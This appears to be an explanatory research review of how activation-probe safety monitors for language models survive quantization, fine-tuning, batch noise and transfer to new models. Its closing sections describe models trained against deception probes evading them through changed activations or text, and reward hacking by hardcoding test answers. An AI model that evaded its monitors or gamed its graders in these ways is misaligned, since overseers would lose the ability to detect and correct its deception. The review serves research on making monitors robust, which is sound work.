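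An update can also shift all of a monitor's scores together, which does not affect AUC. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that frozen probes kept an AUC between 0.750 and 0.995 after fine-tuning on harmful examples, but at their original threshold they were at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 cases. Duan's criteria use only AUC, so they would not detect such a shift. More of the monitors in Duan's benchmark may therefore have become unusable at their old thresholds than the failure rates indicate.

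### Why rounding does less damage

The simplest kind of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. If the weights in one row lie between −0.7 and 0.7, a 4-bit format with levels from −7 to 7 has a step of 0.1, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. With 8 bits the step is about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes 0.231.

Duan argues that probes still work after quantization because designers of quantization methods try to preserve the model's outputs, which tends to preserve the activations too. Fine-tuning is meant to change what the model does, so it doesn't have this constraint.

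The direction of the errors may also matter. Rounding errors are fairly random, so they spread over many directions. As calculated earlier, a shift of length r in a random direction changes a probe's score by only about |w|r/√d. In Qwen2.5-7B, where d is 3,584, that is about a sixtieth of the largest possible change. A rank-16 adapter pushes the output of each matrix along the same 16 directions for every input. If one of these directions overlaps with w, the changes add up instead of cancelling.

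Quantization can still damage individual sparse autoencoder features. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied a frozen sparse autoencoder to Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding the model's weights. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9 on the same 500,000 tokens.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
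|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At 7 bits, the model's perplexity was slightly lower than before, although nearly a fifth of its features no longer matched. An engineer who checked only the model's outputs would have approved this version without noticing the mismatch.

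The last row shows much more damage than 4-bit NF4 quantization did to linear probes on a model of the same family, which it hardly affected. This is partly because the sparse-autoencoder study used cruder rounding, with one scale for a whole row of weights, whereas NF4 uses a separate scale for each small block. The cruder rounding raised the model's perplexity by 46%, which is a noticeable loss of quality. The test for survival was also strict. If quantization adds independent noise to a feature, noise with 23% of the feature's variance lowers the correlation to 0.9. Such a feature could still be useful in a classifier, especially one that adds up many features and so averages out some of the noise. At 6 bits, all the features that failed the test still had a correlation of at least 0.5.

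The risk is greatest for monitors that depend on a few weak features. At 6 bits, only 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. The study simulated the rounding, so the percentages may differ for the quantization methods companies use. An earlier and broader study, *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), found no major change in the number of inactive neurons and no effect serious enough to discourage quantization. It noted, however, that effects could depend on the task and the model.

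### Same weights, slightly different numbers

Activations can change even when the weights stay the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times.

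Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, varying the batch size between 4 and 16 and the number format among float32, float16 and bfloat16. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved activations by about 1% of their length, roughly eight times as far as in float16, which keeps three more binary digits of precision.

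For probes on the last token of the prompt, this noise changed only 0.076% of verdicts and never changed accuracy by more than 0.47 percentage points. In float32, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

The noise mattered more once the model began to write. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can decide which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ. In bfloat16, a different batch size led to a different word at position 20 of the response in about a quarter of cases. By that position, 2.8% of the probes' verdicts had changed across all the comparisons. Khatri traced nearly all of this to the text. Where the two runs had produced the same words at every recorded position, 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where the words differed. About a fifth of the cases were of the second kind:

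0.206 × 12.9% + 0.794 × 0.15% ≈ 2.8%

Verdicts changed in both directions about equally often, so accuracy changed by only 0.31 points on average and AUC hardly at all. An operator who looked only at these metrics would miss the changed verdicts. The changes matter when someone reruns a conversation to investigate an alarm, because the model may write different text and the alarm may not recur. Khatri recommends either using software whose results do not depend on batch size or passing the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe.

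Spam and sentiment are easy to detect, so few examples lie close to the threshold. Khatri expects safety monitors, which must classify harder cases at low false positive rates, to be more sensitive. Busy commercial servers also use larger and more varied batches than this study did.

One combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely. Float16 can't store numbers above 65,504, and the model produced larger activations. At the three deeper layers tested, every recorded activation became "not a number", a marker for an invalid result. Checking whether a "not a number" score is above the threshold always returns false, so a monitor that doesn't test for this marker would never raise an alarm. In this case the model's own outputs were also invalid, so an operator would probably have noticed.

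### Keeping the probe on an unchanged model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training as well as its monitors. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to prefer safe responses, then fine-tuned it on ordinary, harmless instructions. After the fine-tuning, attempts to make it give harmful answers succeeded 50% of the time, up from 5.8%. Blocking every response that a frozen probe flagged cut that rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

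Guan and colleagues passed the finished conversations through a second model, Qwen2.5-32B, and applied the probe to its activations rather than the fine-tuned model's. The second model never changed, so the experiment did not test whether a probe survives representation drift. It does suggest that an operator could avoid the problem by keeping an old model solely to run the probe. Fine-tuning would then affect the monitor only by changing the text it receives.

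The second model has to process every conversation, which removes most of the computing savings of a probe, and its activations can reflect only the text, not anything else inside the model that wrote it. A text classifier may therefore be the better choice. On responses written by Qwen2.5-32B itself, Qwen3Guard, a classifier with only 4 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.971 for the type of probe that Guan and colleagues used for blocking.

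### Larger models and longer training

Duan's models had 2 and 7 billion parameters, the adapters were small, and one of the four monitors used synthetic prompts. Companies often deploy far larger models, and post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can change every weight over several stages. There is little evidence on whether frozen monitors survive such changes.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested frozen probes on larger models. They fitted probes to separate true from false statements about simple matters such as cities and translations, then trained the models on synthetic documents describing an AI system with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. With the statements in chat format and no system prompt, the average AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.899 on four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, and from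 0.982 to 0.939 on Llama-3.3-70B. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, the AUC after training was 1.000, but this was measured on only one fine-tuned version and only with the plain statements. The probes for the other two models had also scored 1.000 on the plain statements before training.

How the adapter was trained also mattered. When Nutter and colleagues used the same documents but trained the adapter on the base version of Qwen3-14B, then added it to the finished assistant, the AUC fell only to 0.949.

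In a harder test, the frozen probes had to separate statements that real things exist from statements that fictional things exist. On Qwen3-14B, AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65, while on Llama-3.3-70B it fell only to 0.82. Some of this drop may reflect a change in the models rather than stale probes. The training also made the models more inclined to treat fictional things as real, so a probe that rated Harry Potter as more real than before might have been detecting that change correctly. A drop in a monitor's measured accuracy can therefore mean that the labels no longer match what the model represents.

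The smaller losses on the larger models are encouraging, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The truth of simple statements is also a broad property that probes detect easily, more like what Duan's stable monitors detect than like personal information, whose monitor was fragile. These updates were also adapters, so none of these tests followed a safety monitor through a full post-training run.

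Refitting helped less in a public post-training run that used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model to write code. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports that the accuracy of a frozen probe for facts stated in the prompt fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during the run. A refitted probe reached only 0.792, recovering about half of the loss, compared with 98% in Duan's tests. Longer training may therefore sometimes weaken a signal as well as move it.

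## Can a monitor be carried over to a new model?

Developers also replace models outright. An operator can run the old probe unchanged on a later checkpoint of the same training run, or on a chat or reasoning model built from the same base. The probe needs some form of translation before it can be used on a model from an unrelated family.

### Later checkpoints of one training run

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints of OLMo3-7B and Apertus-8B and applied them to later ones. These probes predict whether the model will solve a given problem in maths, coding or general knowledge. They don't detect harm, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety monitors.

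The best design was a small transformer that receives activations from every layer. Trained at step 200,000 of OLMo3-7B, it had an AUC of 0.764 there and 0.751 on the final checkpoint. On Apertus-8B, a probe trained at step 400,000 scored 0.743 on the final checkpoint, while a new probe trained on that checkpoint scored 0.786. The AUC of a probe built as a LoRA adapter fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the OLMo run. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the adapter no longer fitting as the weights drift. Ordinary linear probes scored only about 0.58 even on the checkpoint they were trained on, so the study can't show whether they would have worked as well on later checkpoints.

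Liu and colleagues also damaged one checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. The model's average success rate fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe still ranked problems by difficulty almost as well as before, with its AUC falling from 0.789 to 0.760, but the success rates it predicted were now far too high.

### Chat and distilled successors

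A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model by instruction tuning, or into a reasoning model by distillation, which here means training it on text from a stronger reasoning model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos trained linear probes on four base models to separate XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones, then applied the probes unchanged to chat and distilled models built from those bases. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training each base model on 800,000 examples, a much larger change than the small adapters in Duan's benchmark.

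| Base model | AUC on the base | Successor | AUC of old probe | AUC of new probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | | Chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | | Chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | | Chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
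| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | | Chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The old probe's AUC on the successors differed from its AUC on the base models by −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a prompt set from a different source, the difference was −0.015 to +0.053. But the successors were slightly easier to classify than the base models, so it is fairer to compare the old probe with a new one trained on the successor. On XSTest, the old probe's AUC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than the new probe's.

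These results may be better than most monitors would achieve. XSTest also supplied the data for the refusal-compliance monitor, the most stable in Duan's benchmark. Tsatsos gave every model plain prompts, without the formatting chat models receive in real use.

The last column of the table gives the angle between the two models' harmfulness directions, each of which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. Under distillation, 38 directions for labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation doesn't seem to be specific to harmfulness.

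In the earlier example with equal noise in every direction, an old probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation a new one could achieve after a 30° rotation. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98%, more than expected from their angles. This can happen, for example, if the new part of the difference lies in a direction where all prompts vary a lot.

Suppose the average activations on safe and unsafe prompts differ by (3, 0) in the base model and by (3, 1.73) in the successor, a rotation of 30°. A probe with w = (1, 0) measures only the first entry, so its separation stays at 3. If both entries have a standard deviation of 1, a new probe that uses both reaches √(3² + 1.73²) = 3.46, and the old probe keeps 87% of that. If the second entry's standard deviation is 5 instead, the best new probe reaches only √(3² + (1.73/5)²) = 3.02, and the old one keeps 99%. The angle alone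 is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle and probe performance.

A reused probe also keeps its faults. On XSTest, the base-model probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, but on OR-Bench the margin was 0.03 to 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. On the distilled models, they flagged 38 to 68% of these prompts, even though the AUC barely changed.

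### Why an unrelated model needs a translation

A probe for Qwen3-4B has 2,560 weights, but an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so the probe can't be applied to it directly. The layers don't correspond one to one either, because Qwen3-4B has 36 and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Researchers usually match layers by relative depth, for example taking the layer 60% of the way through each model.

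A probe trained on one model can fail on another of the same size, because each model has its own axes. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, yet when Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between them, the probes did no better than chance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared small transformers that had learned the same task independently and found that their activations differed by what looked like a random rotation. If the rotation is random, the cosine between the old probe and the correct direction in the new model is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, where d is the number of entries in the activation vector. For 4,096 entries, that is about 0.016.

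More complex monitors have the same problem. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post on the same finding, reports that a sparse autoencoder moved to another copy of the model reconstructed activations worse than always guessing the average activation would. A single matrix that undid the rotation fixed this. The models in these experiments had at most 70 million parameters, and larger models from different companies may differ by more than a rotation.

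### Fitting a map between two models

To find such a matrix, an operator runs both models on the same unlabelled texts. Write h_A(x) for the old model's activation on text x and h_B(x) for the new model's. Linear stitching fits a matrix M and an offset c so that

h_A(x) ≈ M h_B(x) + c.

The old probe can then score the translated activation, and the translation folds into the probe:

w·(M h_B(x) + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_B(x) + (w·c + b).

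The carried probe has weights Mᵀw, where w is the old probe's weights and M maps the new model's activations to the old model's. It takes no more compute to run than any other linear probe. The map has to go in this direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, also tried multiplying w by a map fitted in the opposite direction, and the resulting probe was close to useless whenever the new model was Gemma-3-12B.

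Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted both maps together, T from A to B and S from B to A, by minimising

|T(h_A) − h_B|² + |S(h_B) − h_A|² + α|S(T(h_A)) − h_A|² + α|T(S(h_B)) − h_B|².

The terms with α penalise failure to recover the original activation after converting it to the other model's activation space and back. Across eight classification datasets, a probe transferred from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m was on average about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160m. These conditions were favourable because both models are very small and were trained on the same data.

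Sadeghi and Becker tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment on three unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts. The carried probes' AUC exceeded chance (0.5) by 81 to 91% as much as the AUC of the new model's own probes did.

This measure makes transfer look better than it is, because AUC changes little near its maximum. The same probes kept only 65 to 79% of the separation between the two groups. In the earlier example, the AUC was 0.983 and recall at 1% false positives was 75%. If a probe kept 65% of the separation in that example after being carried over, its AUC would be 0.916, which is 86% of the original above-chance AUC, but its recall at the same false-positive rate would be only 35%.

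An orthogonal Procrustes map is more restricted. It can rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. If both models have the same width, it is the matrix R that minimises

Σₓ |R(h_A(x) − μ_A) − (h_B(x) − μ_B)|², subject to RᵀR = I,

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations. The solution takes one step. Put the centred activations into matrices A₀ and B₀ with one row per text, compute the singular value decomposition B₀ᵀA₀ = UΣVᵀ, and set R = UVᵀ. The carried probe is Rw. If the widths differ, or there are fewer texts than entries, R preserves lengths and angles only within a smaller subspace.

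In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested Procrustes maps on all 30 ordered pairs of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They fitted each map on 600 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset.

| What the probe detects | AUC of carried probe | AUC of new probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
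| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| True statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Hard maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Mean-shift probes, whose weight vector w is the average positive activation minus the average negative one, transferred better than logistic regression on most tasks. With thresholds that flagged 5% of XSTest's safe prompts, the carried mean-shift probe caught 81% of the unsafe ones and the carried logistic probe caught 51%. A newly trained mean-shift probe caught 86%. Logistic regression tends to give weight to directions in which activations vary little, and Alpman and Altun found that those directions match poorly between models.

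The thresholds in that test came from other safe XSTest prompts. When Alpman and Altun instead set the thresholds using harmless prompts from a different dataset, the carried probe flagged 31% of the safe XSTest prompts and the new probe flagged 27%. An operator therefore needs harmless examples from the new model's use to set the threshold for either probe.

A probe may also have to keep working through several model replacements in a row. Alpman and Altun carried probes from one model to a second and then a third, using different sentences for each map. On five tasks, the typical chain kept 96 to nearly 100% of the above-chance AUC of a direct transfer, but the worst chain kept only 47%.

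### Relative representations

Instead of fitting a map, an operator can describe each activation in terms that don't depend on the model's axes. A relative representation lists how similar an activation is to those of a fixed set of texts, called anchors. With anchors a₁ to aₖ,

r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ))],

where s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)) is the angle between two vectors. Rotating every activation leaves all these angles unchanged. The list also has k entries whatever the model's width, so a probe trained on such lists from one model can take lists from another. In Bakker and Louizos's main version, h(x) is the activations from every layer joined into one long vector, which avoids having to match layers.

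The anchors were 300 or 600 examples from each task's training data. Each new model was given the old probe that had transferred best among the other models with labels. Probes transferred within the original groups of models kept 85 to 99% of the above-chance AUC, depending on the type of task. Transfer to three model families outside those groups was much less consistent.

| What the probe predicts | New probe | Carried within the group | To OLMo-3-7B | To Gemma-3-12B | To GPT-OSS-20B |
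|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a trivia question | 0.937 | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| Own maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | – | – | 0.524 |

The column for new probes gives averages within the original groups. The BeaverTails scores for the outside families are unreliable because only 1.0 to 4.8% of those models' responses were unsafe. The failure on maths is clearer, because a new probe on GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.787, so the model's activations did contain the information that the old probe failed to detect. The same happened when the new model was Llama-3.2-3B and the task was to identify true answers in TruthfulQA.

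Probes seem to transfer especially poorly to weak models. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 when applied to a Llama model with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of a new probe for the larger model. A probe transferred from the larger model to the smaller one scored close to chance.

In Bakker and Louizos's refusal fine-tuning test, described earlier, ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUC. Relative representations that combined six layers lost at most 0.012 on Qwen2.5-7B and about 0.04 on Qwen2.5-3B. Single-layer relative representations did worse than ordinary probes on all four updates to the 7B model and lost up to 0.13. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from combining layers. An ordinary probe on all six layers could have settled this, but the test did not include one.

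The probes in this test compared new activations with the anchors' activations from before the update. Recomputing the anchors' activations with the updated model helped most of the single-layer probes but made the six-layer version worse in several cases. If fine-tuning had only rotated the activations, recomputing would have restored the original angles, so these updates must have changed more than the activations' orientation.

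Alpman and Altun compared the two approaches on four tasks. Their carried mean-shift probes had a median AUC of 0.88, against 0.71 for Bakker and Louizos's method. But they used the same 600 neutral sentences as anchors for every task, whereas Bakker and Louizos had taken anchors from the task's own data. The comparison shows that Procrustes maps work better when the anchors are unrelated to the task, but not which method is better when an operator has suitable anchors.

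### Why a closer match can transfer worse

Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps, including neural networks and ridge regression, which is linear stitching with a penalty on large entries in M. All of them matched the two models' activations more closely than Procrustes did but transferred probes less well. With 20,000 sentences, the cosine between translated and real activations was 0.80 for ridge regression and 0.65 for Procrustes, but the average AUC of the carried probes was 0.870 for ridge regression and 0.891 for Procrustes.

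Part of the difference in fit arises because a rotation can't correct for one model having longer activation vectors than another. Adding a single scale factor closed about two fifths of the gap in explained variance. That part of the gap doesn't affect a probe's AUC, because the scale factor multiplies every score by the same number.

The rest of the explanation is that the maps minimise the average error on neutral text, where a few directions account for nearly all the variation. In Alpman and Altun's data, a quarter of the directions held 97% of it. Errors in the other directions add little to the total, and when a direction is hard to predict, guessing close to its mean gives a smaller error than guessing far from it. Ridge regression therefore shrinks these directions. On average, it multiplied the quarter with the most variation by 0.88 and the quarter with the least by 0.12. A probe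 may depend heavily on the directions that the map has shrunk.

Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 1 on average in a direction with a standard deviation of 2, and by 3 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1. A mean-shift probe has weights (1, 3), and its separation is

(1×1 + 3×3) / √(1²×2² + 3²×1²) = 2.77,

which gives an AUC of 0.975. If the map multiplies the two directions by 0.88 and 0.12, the carried probe has weights (0.88, 0.36). Its separation is 1.09 and its AUC is 0.78. Most of its score now comes from the noisier direction, which says little about harm. A rotation would have kept the weights in proportion.

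Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that this doesn't always matter. In 10 of their 12 comparisons, ridge regression and Procrustes carried probes about equally well, and in the other two ridge regression was better. They used a different kind of probe and different texts, either of which could explain the disagreement. Their maps explained only 13 to 47% of the variance on the texts used to test the probes, yet most of the above-chance AUC survived, so an operator can't judge a carried probe by how well the map fits.

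The choice of text for fitting the map can matter more than the amount. Alpman and Altun replaced the 600 sentences with 600 pieces of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text. On unfamiliar attacks that plant instructions in a prompt, this raised the AUC of the carried mean-shift probes from 0.78 to 0.89. Using 5,000 sentences of the original kind raised it only to 0.85.

### When the label depends on the model

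Whether a model will misbehave depends on the model, unlike whether a prompt asks for something harmful. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict when a model would change its answer to agree with the user. When they carried the probes over to a new model, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-shift probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes.

Much of this loss came from differences in the models' behavior. On prompts where the user's opinion contradicted both models' answers, the models either both gave in or both kept their answers only 70% of the time. These disagreements accounted for nearly all of the mean-shift probes' loss on those prompts. A perfect translation would not have helped, because the probe was still predicting what the old model would do.

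The evidence on deception is mixed. *Rift* reports that a linear probe for lies transferred between model families even when the lies followed a different template. But after the researchers matched lies and honest answers for length, the transfer held up for only two of the three families.

### Transfer or retrain?

Carrying a probe over to a new model saves labels, but not many on most of these tasks. Alpman and Altun found that a new probe needed at most 4 labelled examples to match a carried one on XSTest, 19 on hh-rlhf, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500. Averaging probes carried from several model families raised these figures to 6 for XSTest, 27 for TruthfulQA and more than 64 for both hh-rlhf and MATH-500.

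An operator who still has the original labelled prompts can run them through the new model and fit a new probe. This requires no new labels if the existing ones describe the prompts and not the model's behaviour. For XSTest, retraining means processing 450 short prompts once, whereas a Procrustes map requires running 600 sentences through both models. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining in this case, and see transfer as useful mainly when the original texts have been deleted, are private or belong to another company.

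Relative representations are practical when the old model is no longer available, because only the new model needs to process the anchor texts. But the version that combines all layers must store about 148 megabytes of anchor activations and takes about 7 milliseconds per prompt on a processor, compared with roughly a thousandth of a millisecond for a carried-over linear probe.

Carrying a monitor over saves even fewer labels once the operator has to check the result. Bakker and Louizos could detect the failures on GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.2-3B only because they had labels for the new model. An operator who has collected the roughly 300 harmless cases needed for a 1% threshold, and harmful cases to measure recall, could usually use some of them to train a new probe.

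## What happens when a model is trained against its monitor?

Quantization and ordinary fine-tuning don't target a model's monitor score, but developers can also train a model specifically to lower that score, hoping its behaviour will improve. Any training or search process that rewards a low score puts the monitor under optimisation pressure. This can lead to obfuscation, in which the score falls but the behaviour stays bad. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that optimisation can defeat activation probes, although some designs resist it better than others.

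### How the pressure arises

Most training rewards responses that look good to a grader, and a model may produce such responses for the wrong reasons. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) suggests that activations could help developers specify goals that are hard to define from text alone. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that someone was watching.

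In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a grader assigns each a reward, and training makes the higher-reward responses more likely. A developer can train against the monitor by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response it flags. In other kinds of fine-tuning, the developer can add the monitor's score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, or use the score to choose which of two responses training should favour.

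Pressure to evade the monitor can also build up without any such term. Suppose a developer trains away every behaviour the monitor flags, continues with ordinary training, and repeats the cycle. The forum post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares this to natural selection, because the behaviours that survive each round are the ones the monitor misses.

Suppose there are 100 cases each of two kinds of misbehaviour, and the monitor catches 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. Its overall recall is 50%. Removing everything it flags leaves 10 cases of the first kind and 90 of the second. On new cases in those proportions, its recall is 18%, and after another round of removal it is 11%. Recall falls because the mix of misbehaviour has changed, even though the monitor and the activations for each kind have not.

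### Honest behaviour, changed activations or changed text

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible outcomes of training a model against a deception detector. The model may become honest. It may remain deceptive while its activations change so that they no longer trigger the detector (obfuscated activations). Or it may remain deceptive but write different text that the detector gives a low score (an obfuscated policy, where "policy" means the model's way of choosing its responses).

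To tell changed activations from changed text, a researcher can run the same response through the original model. Write φ₀(y) for the activations that response y produces in the original model and φ_θ(y) for those it produces in the trained model, whose weights are θ. The difference

s(φ_θ(y)) − s(φ₀(y))

measures how far representation drift has moved the probe's score. Suppose deceptive responses typically scored 0.9 before training and score 0.2 afterwards, but the new responses score 0.7 in the original model. The change in text then accounts for 0.2 of the fall and the change in activations for 0.5.

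| Outcome | Behaviour | Score in the trained model | Score of the same text in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Good | Low | Low |
| Changed activations | Bad | Low | High |
| Changed text | Bad | Low | Low |

The first and last rows have the same scores, so a developer can tell these outcomes apart only by checking the behaviour some other way.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied these outcomes in a coding environment where the model could see the test that would grade its program, so it could hardcode the expected answer instead of solving the problem. This is reward hacking, or getting a high reward through a flaw in the grading. A penalty on long responses made hardcoding the most rewarding choice.

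Activations drifted during reinforcement learning even when the monitor played no part in the reward. The AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, both for frozen probes and for those refitted on the same kind of data after the reinforcement learning. A new probe trained on examples of hardcoding still had an AUC of 1.00, so the activations still encoded whether a solution was hardcoded, but no longer in the direction that the general probes associated with deception.

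The share of the models' responses that called hardcoding acceptable also rose, from 10–40% to 45–65%. A deception probe may therefore have given low scores partly because the models no longer represented hardcoding as dishonest. Those low scores are still a failure if the operator wants the monitor to catch hardcoding.

Adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift in these experiments, but it did encourage changes in the text. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the text changes to how the penalty enters the gradient.

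### Does the gradient pass through the probe?

Training works by computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. In reinforcement learning with a probe penalty, the goal is to maximise

J(θ) = E[R(y) − λ s(φ_θ(y))] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π₀).

Here π_θ(y) is the probability that the trained model writes response y, π₀ is the same for the original model, and E is the average over responses the trained model writes. R(y) is the reward for the task, and λ sets the size of the probe penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets the size of the penalty for that change.

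Policy-gradient methods, the usual way of doing this, estimate the gradient of the first term as

E[(R(y) − λ s(φ_θ(y))) ∇ log π_θ(y)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The probe's score only multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability. In a full derivative there would be a second term, −λ E[∇ s(φ_θ(y))], because the weights affect the activations as well as the choice of text. Policy-gradient methods leave it out, since they treat the reward of each finished response as a fixed number. They never compute which change in the weights would give the same text a lower score.

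The alternative is direct backpropagation, where the gradient does pass through the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) minimises

L(θ) = (1/n) Σₜ max(0, 1 + s(φ_θ(t))) + β KL(π₀ ‖ π_θ),

where t runs over the n tokens of the model's responses. In this study a positive score means harmful or dishonest, and the penalty on a token disappears once its score is −1 or lower. For a linear probe, the gradient of each active penalty with respect to the activation is w. Training therefore pushes the activation directly against w, which is the worst case calculated earlier.

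A policy gradient can still indirectly reward a lower probe score. Suppose a model writes two dishonest responses, which each earn a task reward of 1 and get probe scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and an honest response with a probe score of 0.1. With λ = 1, each response's reward is its task reward minus its probe score. Many methods then make a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

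| Response | Difference from the average if the honest response earns 1 | Difference if it earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest, scored 0.9 | −0.47 | −0.13 |
| Dishonest, scored 0.3 | +0.13 | +0.47 |
| Honest, scored 0.1 | +0.33 | −0.33 |

Training favours the honest response most if that response succeeds, and otherwise favours the dishonest response with the lower monitor score. The penalty is the same size in both cases.

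The argument about gradients therefore rules out a direct push on the activations of a given text, but not changes to the text itself or drift as a side effect of learning the task. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, adds that if undetected deception happens by chance, a policy gradient will reinforce it. A partial step toward such deception can also earn a little more reward, so training could reach it gradually.

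Taufeeque and colleagues found that training could still produce honest models when both the probe penalty (λ) and the KL penalty (β) were high enough. A higher λ penalizes detected deception more heavily. A higher β keeps the model closer to the original, which rarely wrote hardcoded solutions or the unusual text that got deceptive responses past the detector. The resulting honest models passed all the tests as often as models trained without any incentive to hack. This held for all four models in the study.

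### A penalty that moved the activations anyway

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) later found that an ordinary reward penalty can shift activations away from the probe. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in three environments (coding, medical advice and short biographies), each with a grading flaw that the model discovered without prompting. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

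The probe in the coding environment used a design from Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini and was trained on general examples of deception. When the probe flagged a response, the model lost as much reward as a correct solution would earn. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the resulting models solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

The text changed first, so the probe missed many hacks even when it was run on the original model's activations for that text. After hacking had become common, the trained model's activations also shifted, which lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Examining only the final model would not have revealed this order.

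Two further results suggest that the penalty caused the shift. First, the probe read layer 22, and the scores of similar probes fell at layers 18 and 22, did not fall at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. There is no reason to expect ordinary drift to concentrate around the layer the probe read. Second, the shift did not appear when Wong and colleagues dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, although the model still learned to hack in some of those runs.

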